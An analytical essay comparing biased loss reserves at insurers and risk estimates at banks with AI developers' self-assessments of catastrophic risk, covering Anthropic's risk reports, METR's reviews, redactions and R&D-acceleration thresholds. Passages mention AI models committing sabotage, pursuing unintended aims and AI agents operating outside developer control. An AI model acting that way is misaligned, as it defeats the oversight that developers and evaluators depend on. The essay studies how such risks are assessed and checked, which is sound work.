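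The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, has repeatedly warned chief actuaries about this kind of optimism. The Bank's *Joining the dots* (2018) said that optimism about future underwriting could lead to inadequate reserves. A year later, Orr's *Feedback from recent PRA reserving reviews* said that some firms had focused heavily on the chance of claims turning out well and had chosen optimistic initial expected loss ratios, which carry that optimism into Bornhuetter-Ferguson reserves.

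Warnings did not always work. According to i-law, the PRA said in a later letter to insurers of financial risks that this bias had persisted since its letter the year before, even though claims were getting worse. The PRA wrote to chief actuaries again in October 2022 and followed up in June 2023 with a review of how firms had responded. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the PRA used its priorities for 2026 to warn insurers against overly optimistic assumptions about future underwriting as prices fall.

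The PRA has also warned that executives may be inappropriately challenging actuaries' judgments to improve their own results, according to Insurance Insider's *PRA raises warning flag on reserving*. An actuary who picks a low expected loss ratio may honestly believe the business plan, or may want to avoid a dispute with the person who wrote it.

### Overconfidence and care

Some managers may be sincerely too optimistic. *CEO Overconfidence and Earnings Management* (Berry-Stölzle, Eastman and Xu, 2018) found that insurers with overconfident chief executives set lower reserves. The sample was 317 observations of 40 insurers from 1991 to 2014, according to Business Record's *University Research*. The study used two measures of overconfidence. The first was whether chief executives had twice held on to stock options that, according to a model, they should have cashed in. The second was whether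 they were among the biggest buyers of their own company's shares.

Both measures could also reflect a financial motive, since chief executives with more options and shares have more reason to under-reserve on purpose. They may also buy shares because they know good news that outsiders don't. Berry-Stölzle told Business Record that the research doesn't yet show how a chief executive's confidence affects the reserve.

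Ames, Lao and colleagues (2023) found in *The influence of uncertainty on financial reporting behavior* that insurers more exposed to a year's catastrophes made smaller reserve errors, in either direction, as a share of premiums. If errors came only from the difficulty of forecasting, they should have been larger at these insurers, whose losses were harder to predict. The study used 6,086 observations of insurers from 2004 to 2013, and the researchers estimated each insurer's exposure from the premiums it collected in the affected states and lines of insurance. The link between exposure and smaller errors was stronger at listed insurers, and among those it was stronger where more analysts followed the company or where institutions owned more of it.

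Ames and colleagues conclude that managers estimate more carefully when outsiders want better information. If so, some of the error in ordinary years is avoidable, even if unintentional. But insurers exposed to hurricanes tend to sell more property insurance, whose claims settle quickly and are easier to estimate. The main regression doesn't control for the share of long-tail business, so the difference in business could explain part of the result. That difference less easily explains why the link was stronger at insurers followed by more analysts.

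### What industry totals leave open

A shared error can still be deliberate, because insurers can share a motive. The 1986 tax reform gave many of them a reason to over-reserve in the same year, and a price war can reduce all their profits at once, which gives them a reason to under-reserve.

Suppose a jump in court awards leaves every insurer's reserve short by 4 percent of assets. All managers also trim their reserves by 1 percent of assets to improve profits, and the fifth of insurers closest to a regulatory limit trim another 2 percent. The average shortfall is 5.4 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much was deliberate. A regression with year effects would detect the extra 2 percent near the limit but miss the 1 percent that all managers trimmed. Studies that use year effects therefore avoid mistaking a shared surprise for manipulation, but they can understate how much manipulation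 there was.

Surprises don't affect all insurers equally, however. S&P Global Market Intelligence listed 20 insurers' revisions in other liability for 2025, and half raised their estimates while half lowered them, Carrier Management reported. Liberty Mutual added $1.3 billion, while Swiss Re cut over $700 million. S&P attributes such differences partly to each company's mix of business and how cautiously it had reserved before, so an honest surprise can have the largest effect on insurers that also have a motive to bias their estimates.

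Comparing insurers with similar business reduces this problem. Surprise is an even less plausible explanation when insurers' motive to misstate reserves changes while their claims stay the same. For example, private insurers overstated their reserves less after SSAP 101 took effect.

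## How AI developers estimate their own catastrophic risk

AI developers have to judge how likely their models are to contribute to a very large harm, and whether their safeguards are strong enough to prevent it. These questions are less definite than the size of a loss reserve. Developers publish safety frameworks, which contain their rules, and system cards, which describe one model at its release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports on its models as a whole. These reports give the clearest view of the practice because they are long and outside reviewers have examined several of them.

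### Thresholds that developers write themselves

Most frameworks consist of capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers systems that automate or dramatically accelerate research, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

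OpenAI and Google have similar schemes. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". At all three companies, the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them.

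The developer can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

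AI developers' own employees write the risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". For a later report, Anthropic gave the full text to an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and to technical staff more broadly, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It removed passages from the public version that it thought could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information.

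Developers draw on tests of what a model can do, attempts to provoke bad behavior, records of how staff use the model, and staff opinion. They also argue from experience. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, starts with expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, then turns to test results. The company's policy doesn't specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks it is too early to be that precise. Anthropic instead asks for a strong argument, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

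Judgment matters most at the last step, when a developer turns its analysis into a rating. Anthropic's overall ratings are words such as "very low" and "low", with no probability attached, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now score near the top of its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is. It also raised a past risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding that the filters that block dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months.

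### Relying on what staff think

When models have become too capable for the existing tests, developers rely more on opinion. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

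A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 20 say no. If one in seven of the company's researchers thought the model could, all 20 would still say no about 5 percent of the time. A larger sample would make this less likely, but it wouldn't help if most of the staff shared the same mistaken view.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and wrote *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to account for the changes.

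In March 2026, however, METR reviewed a different report on the same model and found the evidence generally clear (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's weak use of the survey may therefore reflect how hard it is to measure automated research more than how carefully the company works in general.

### The disagreement over the August 2026 report

The dispute that followed was about the same threshold. Anthropic considers itself to have crossed it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The acceleration test has several parts:

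- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally gets a threefold gain each year from extra computing power and another threefold gain from better methods, which multiply to ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

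The August report covered the period to July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

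METR read both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the public version understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 raises the yearly gain from ninefold to about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15.

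Anthropic had reasons for its wording. The estimate was below 2, and the people who made it expected any revision to lower it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was also fairly confident that AI did not cause the 2025 speedup, although it believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about how much of the uncertainty should have been made public.

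METR also assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

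The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Given this uncertainty, two careful people could easily disagree about whether the acceleration had reached a threshold of exactly 2.

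Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contradict a factor of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labor must become about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so if computing power grows at its usual pace, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher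 because ideas also get harder to find.

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She read the published report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions removed METR's reasons for thinking AI explains most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions also removed the analysis of what might slow progress.

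Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, since any competitor would value a detailed account of how to do research twice as fast. But it also means that the strongest evidence about this threshold will often be what a company most wants to keep private.

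### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
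| November 2 | First amendment | This has happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card covers only one model. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it had made its decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

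A good argument for counting expectations is that benchmarks measure models a company has already built, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. But forecasts are harder to check than benchmark results. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR couldn't publish. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

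Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' behavior more systematically, and publish the results for outside review. None of these measures pauses training. The stricter recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

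This one disagreement does not show motive. A company that wanted to stay under its threshold might have written the August report as Anthropic did, but honest authors who had an estimate just under 2 and thought it too high might have done the same. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, without which METR couldn't have found the discrepancy. The November decision doesn't show motive either, because the company may have been responding to new data, to METR's findings or to its lawyers. It wrote "may imminently meet" three days before METR published, but METR's staff had been working with it for months by then.

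### What developers gain from each answer

The financial stakes are large. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. That revenue is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model wouldn't cost the company all of this, since customers could keep using the old ones, but it needs rapid growth to meet its commitments.

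Competition adds to the pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. The research threshold therefore covers what the company says it needs to survive, so a strict response to crossing it would be expensive.

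The share sale gave Anthropic conflicting incentives about disclosing risk. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, so it published the August risk report while preparing for the sale. Alarming news might have put investors off. But US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives it a reason to disclose risks there that it might leave out elsewhere. Mowshowitz still thought the October version played down the danger.

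Developers can also gain from a high estimate. A company that says AI has doubled the pace of its research is both warning the public and telling investors that its plan is working. High estimates can also support calls for regulation, and a large company can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small rival. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers. It also recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to burden its rivals.

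Companies sometimes make sacrifices that their policies don't clearly require. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In October, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic had also disclosed a good deal in its August report that it could have withheld, some of it alarming, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

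### Who checks the assessments

Outside reviewers have gained more freedom to publish. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For the two November reports, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

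In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

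These evaluators still depend on the companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and all five have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that annoyed a developer could lose that access. This dependence didn't stop METR from publicly criticizing two Anthropic reports in 2026.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having access to several companies at once made them easier to compare. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start operating outside their developers' control. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

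Anthropic has a trust that is meant to provide some independence, and its members have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

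Governments also do some testing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It said this supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. In the US, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can see leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this has become a licensing system in practice.

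State laws deal more directly with what developers must publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but they still rely on the company for most of the evidence about its models.

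Illinois has gone further. Its law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

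## What the insurance evidence predicts for AI developers

Insurers are most likely to bias a reserve estimate when managers gain from the error and nobody can show at the time that the figure is wrong. AI developers meet both conditions, so their estimates of their own catastrophic risk should show similar biases. But these estimates differ from loss reserves in ways that affect the likely size of the bias and whether anyone could measure it.

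### Why quiet years prove little

An insurer pays most of the claims in its reserve within a few years, and those payments reveal a reserve that was too low, even if managers would rather hide it. An AI catastrophe may never happen, or may happen only once, so a developer has no similar series of outcomes to check its estimate against.

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe from one developer's models is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and the two seem equally likely at first. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, at the lower risk and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, at the higher one. These probabilities are so close that ten years without a catastrophe barely favor the lower estimate.

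| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Chance if the yearly risk is 1% | Probability that the lower risk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 52% |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.605 | 61% |
| 330 | 0.719 | 0.036 | 95% |

A developer that reported an annual risk of 0.1 percent when the true risk was 1 percent would still have a 60 percent chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe. Combining companies' records helps only a little. Five developers with the same but independent risks would produce 50 company-years in a decade. If none of them had a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should then give the lower one a 61 percent probability. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because most of those years would involve models much less capable than the latest ones.

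A catastrophe would be more informative. One within ten years is 9.6 times as likely if the higher risk is the true one, so it would raise the probability that the higher risk is true from 50 to 91 percent. It wouldn't show that the developer's estimate had been dishonest.

An AI developer's risk estimate can also change the outcome it describes, whereas setting a higher loss reserve doesn't prevent car accidents. A developer that takes its own warning seriously may add safeguards and prevent the harm, and the warning would then look like a false alarm. A developer also has less reason of its own than an insurer to get the estimate right. An insurer that under-reserves must make up the shortfall itself, at least until it fails, but most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

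### What banks do with probabilities

Banks are a closer comparison than insurers in one respect, because they estimate probabilities. Regulators use some of those estimates to set the capital that banks must hold, so a bank that reports less risk can hold less capital.

One such estimate is value-at-risk, the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. It can be checked against each day's trading results. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was 0.54, but when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

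Bigger risk-taking by weak banks would not explain the result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, and losses should still exceed it only one day in a hundred. The study also compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of shocks common to all banks. The remaining innocent explanation is that a bank's model gets worse just after its capital falls.

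To test that, Begley and colleagues used a rule that penalizes a bank with closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements if its losses exceed its estimate five or more times in a year. Banks just past this limit exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the following quarter as banks just below it. The researchers argue that banks below the limit had a strong reason to stay below it, while banks above it had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks that exceeded their estimates five times may also have worse models than banks that did so four times, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

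Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and each bank must tell US regulators how likely it thinks the borrower is to default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared 15 banks' estimates for the same loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, by as much as one percentage point. The median estimate was only 0.7 percent.

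Plosser and Santos found the same link when they compared each bank with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link arises because some banks are sincerely more optimistic and hold less capital for that reason. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest charged on loans, which suggests that the banks left information out of their estimates that they used when setting prices.

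*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied a German reform that let large banks set capital using their own default estimates. Regulators approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. A company could therefore have loans from two banks at a time when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's required capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

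Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, so they apparently knew the risk was no lower. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

The understatement was worse for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The banks' estimates for existing borrowers showed no significant change when a loan moved to the new system, so an auditor who looked only for sudden changes to old estimates would have missed the understatement.

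### Whether missing hindsight makes bias larger

All three bank studies could measure bias because losses and defaults soon followed the estimates. Bias is harder to see when no outcome follows, but it is less clear whether it is also larger.

In the simple model of biased reporting, managers understate by *k*/*c*, their gain divided by the penalty for bias. If nobody will ever prove the estimate wrong, *c* falls and the bias grows. Unlike an insurer, an AI developer also doesn't have to make up for past shortfalls, so it can repeat the same understatement indefinitely.

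Readers who know that nobody can check an estimate may ignore it, which reduces the developer's gain from biasing it. Their skepticism is weak protection where a rule depends on the estimate. If a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards above a risk threshold, the developer can avoid them by reporting a figure below the threshold, even if no reader believes it.

The evidence from banks gives some reason to expect a larger bias. In Plosser and Santos's data, banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates mainly for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. Behn and colleagues found a larger gap between required capital and actual losses where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. These estimates were hard to check when the banks made them, but outsiders could eventually see whether the borrowers defaulted. The bias might be even larger in estimates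 that nobody can check later.

Honest errors should grow too, because forecasters who never see outcomes can't learn from them. A developer's self-assessment could therefore be badly wrong without much manipulation.

### What might push estimates up

Insurers have a tax reason to over-reserve, which partly offsets their reasons to under-reserve. The nearest equivalent for a developer is that a high risk estimate can make its technology look powerful. Investors may pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly, and legislators may listen to it more.

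This benefit doesn't apply equally to every statement. A developer loses little money by predicting that AI will soon transform research, and may attract some, but it loses money immediately by saying that the model it sells today needs stronger safeguards. Developers are therefore likely to make bolder claims about future models and the industry as a whole than about the risks of their current products.

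X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI capable of fully autonomous research by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. The company's "low" risk rating for automated research concerns models that already existed, so it doesn't contradict his estimate.

To find bias, researchers need two figures from the same company for the same quantity and date. The German study used interest rates as evidence of what banks believed. A developer's hiring plans and orders for computing power could similarly show what it believes. If the developer based those plans on research moving at twice its old pace, but reported a pace well below double in that month's risk report, the published figure would be suspect.

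Insurers' tax motive is easiest to detect around a known change in the rules. Researchers could similarly compare AI developers' self-assessments from before and after the new laws in New York and Illinois, but they will need records of the earlier ones.

### Estimates just short of a threshold

Many insurers reported fewer than four unusual IRIS ratios when accurate reserves would have given them four or more, although researchers disagree about whether fear of regulators was the reason. If AI developers behave similarly, their estimates will fall just below capability thresholds more often than later evidence justifies.

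This bias requires a threshold that the developer has strong reason to avoid crossing, and an estimate that a defensible choice could move from one side of it to the other. Developers meet the second condition, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic's August report showed. Whether they meet the first is less certain. Anthropic met its research threshold in November, and none of the measures it then planned under its policy would pause training. Later that month, the company announced a delay to its next model's training, but its policy didn't clearly require one.

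The best way to test this prediction would be to recalculate old estimates using later data. If estimates just below a threshold need raising no more often than estimates far from it, the prediction is wrong. Counting the estimates on each side of the threshold would be a poor test, because a developer might assess its models six times as they improve and stop assessing them once one crosses the threshold. That would leave five estimates below it and one above, even if all six were honest.

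Researchers would also have to record changes to the thresholds. An insurer can't change the IRIS limits, but a developer can rewrite its own policy, so it could avoid crossing a threshold by changing it, without biasing any estimate.

In the bank study, however, the banks just below the penalty limit were the more accurate ones. The limit was on the number of proven mistakes, so another mistake could push a bank over it. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a developer just below one has no similar reason to be careful.

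### More optimism under strain

Financially weak insurers under-reserve more than others, and banks that are short of capital report less risk. Likewise, an AI developer will probably assess its own catastrophic risk more optimistically when it is short of money or falling behind a rival.

The prediction applies only if a worse assessment would threaten something the company urgently needs, such as customers, investment or time. Anthropic probably meets this condition, given its losses, its spending commitments and its statement to investors that it needs AI to accelerate its research. But insurers whose weakness was already well known tended to become more cautious, so a developer under close investigation might do the same.

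All companies can also come under strain at once. Begley and colleagues found that low capital went with more under-reporting when the whole financial system was under stress. A race between AI developers could similarly make all their self-assessments too optimistic, and comparing the developers with one another would not reveal the shared bias.

Researchers could get around this by adapting Plosser and Santos's method. Several outside evaluators would assess the same model, and researchers would track how far the developer's estimate fell below the evaluators' median. If this gap doesn't widen when money is short or competition intensifies, the prediction fails. The data would accumulate slowly, since four developers reporting quarterly for three years would produce only 48 observations, about a tenth of the 497 in the study of banks' trading losses.

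Anthropic's voluntary decision to delay training its next model counts somewhat against the prediction, because the company accepted a disadvantage while under pressure. But the decision doesn't directly show how the company estimates risk, since a company can act cautiously while publishing an optimistic estimate, or the reverse.

### Defensible choices that lean one way

AmTrust's reserve was within its consultant's range every year but almost always below the central estimate. The judgments in a risk self-assessment could follow the same pattern, with each one defensible but most on the low side, if one team makes them all and the evidence allows a wide range of answers. Both conditions clearly hold for AI developers.

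The survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 report, is an example. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several features that could have made the model look less capable:

- The lowest answer employees could give was a chance below 50 percent that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so 1 percent and 49 percent looked the same.
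- The introduction told employees that the company would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose first answers implied more risk, but not with those whose answers implied less.

METR considered the wording and the follow-ups minor issues and the coarse answers a significant one. It saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it had only summaries of those conversations.

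Following up is sensible when someone may have misunderstood a question, but following up only with people who gave one of the answers can make a survey less accurate. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe that a model has crossed a threshold. Two of them misread the question and answer no, while 3 of the other 12 misread it and answer yes. The survey gets five yes answers, close to the true four. If the company then talks only to those five, it correctly changes the three mistaken answers but reports two, half the true number.

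An outside reviewer could list the judgments in each report and record whether each one raised or lowered the estimated risk. A roughly even split over several reports would refute the prediction. A lopsided split would not by itself show bias, because a team that honestly believes its model is safe will make many choices that reflect that belief. METR itself agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

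### Errors that last from report to report

Insurers' revisions tend to continue in the same direction, because managers delay bad news or because cautious methods adjust slowly. Developers' revisions should follow this pattern too if the same staff use similar methods each time. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so there could soon be a useful series of reports for testing this prediction.

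The early signs fit the insurance pattern, but they aren't clear evidence of manipulation. Mowshowitz notes that published estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving rose from at least 1.5 times the old rate to about 1.7 and then about 1.9. However, outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. Neither had a product to protect, so honest misjudgment is a good explanation for at least some of the error.

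The three published estimates also can't be treated as revisions of a single figure, because each drew on different models and the true pace may have been rising. Schedule P follows the same accident year through each later report. A developer could do the same by publishing an estimate in August of the speedup for July 2026, then re-estimating that month's speedup in every later report. If an upward revision doesn't make another one more likely, the errors don't persist.

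Anthropic made one revision of this kind in August, when it changed its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk for the worse because of the gap in its filters. The gap affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Publishing the correction is evidence of some candor, since no requirement comparable to Schedule P forced Anthropic to do so, but the February assessment was already too favorable when Anthropic made it.

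### Risk that moves between categories

Insurers can place reserve errors in the lines of business where tax and capital rules reward them, and banks can also move risk between categories. When interest rates rose in 2022 and bond prices fell, US banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities, which reduced the effect on their reported capital, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024). The reclassification did not reduce the risk. Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026) found in *Underwater* that banks avoided selling bonds at a loss, especially if their regulatory capital excluded losses on bonds they still owned.

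Developers could do something similar wherever their policies treat comparable dangers differently. For example, OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability, but none of Anthropic's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking. Many rules also apply when a company releases a model, and have less effect on a model it uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model apparently stronger than its best public one and didn't plan to release it, but wasn't slowing development broadly. Keeping a model private reduces the risk that customers will misuse it, but not the risk that it accelerates research inside the company.

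Anthropic disclosed the model in this case. It also cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating, so it let problems in one area count against it in another. The prediction would fail if developers moved risks into stricter categories as often as looser ones and outside reviewers found that risks without a threshold grew no faster than risks with one.

### Dependent estimators and reviewers without data

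Financially weak, unlisted insurers under-reserved more when an employee certified the reserve. At Independent Insurance, the outside actuaries failed because managers withheld claims data from them. AI developers' self-assessments should therefore be more biased when the people writing them depend on management, and when reviewers see only what those people chose to include.

Developers' own employees write most of these assessments, and reviewers' access varies greatly. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment rating solely on the company's internal report. For the November work on research speed, METR also had internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa.

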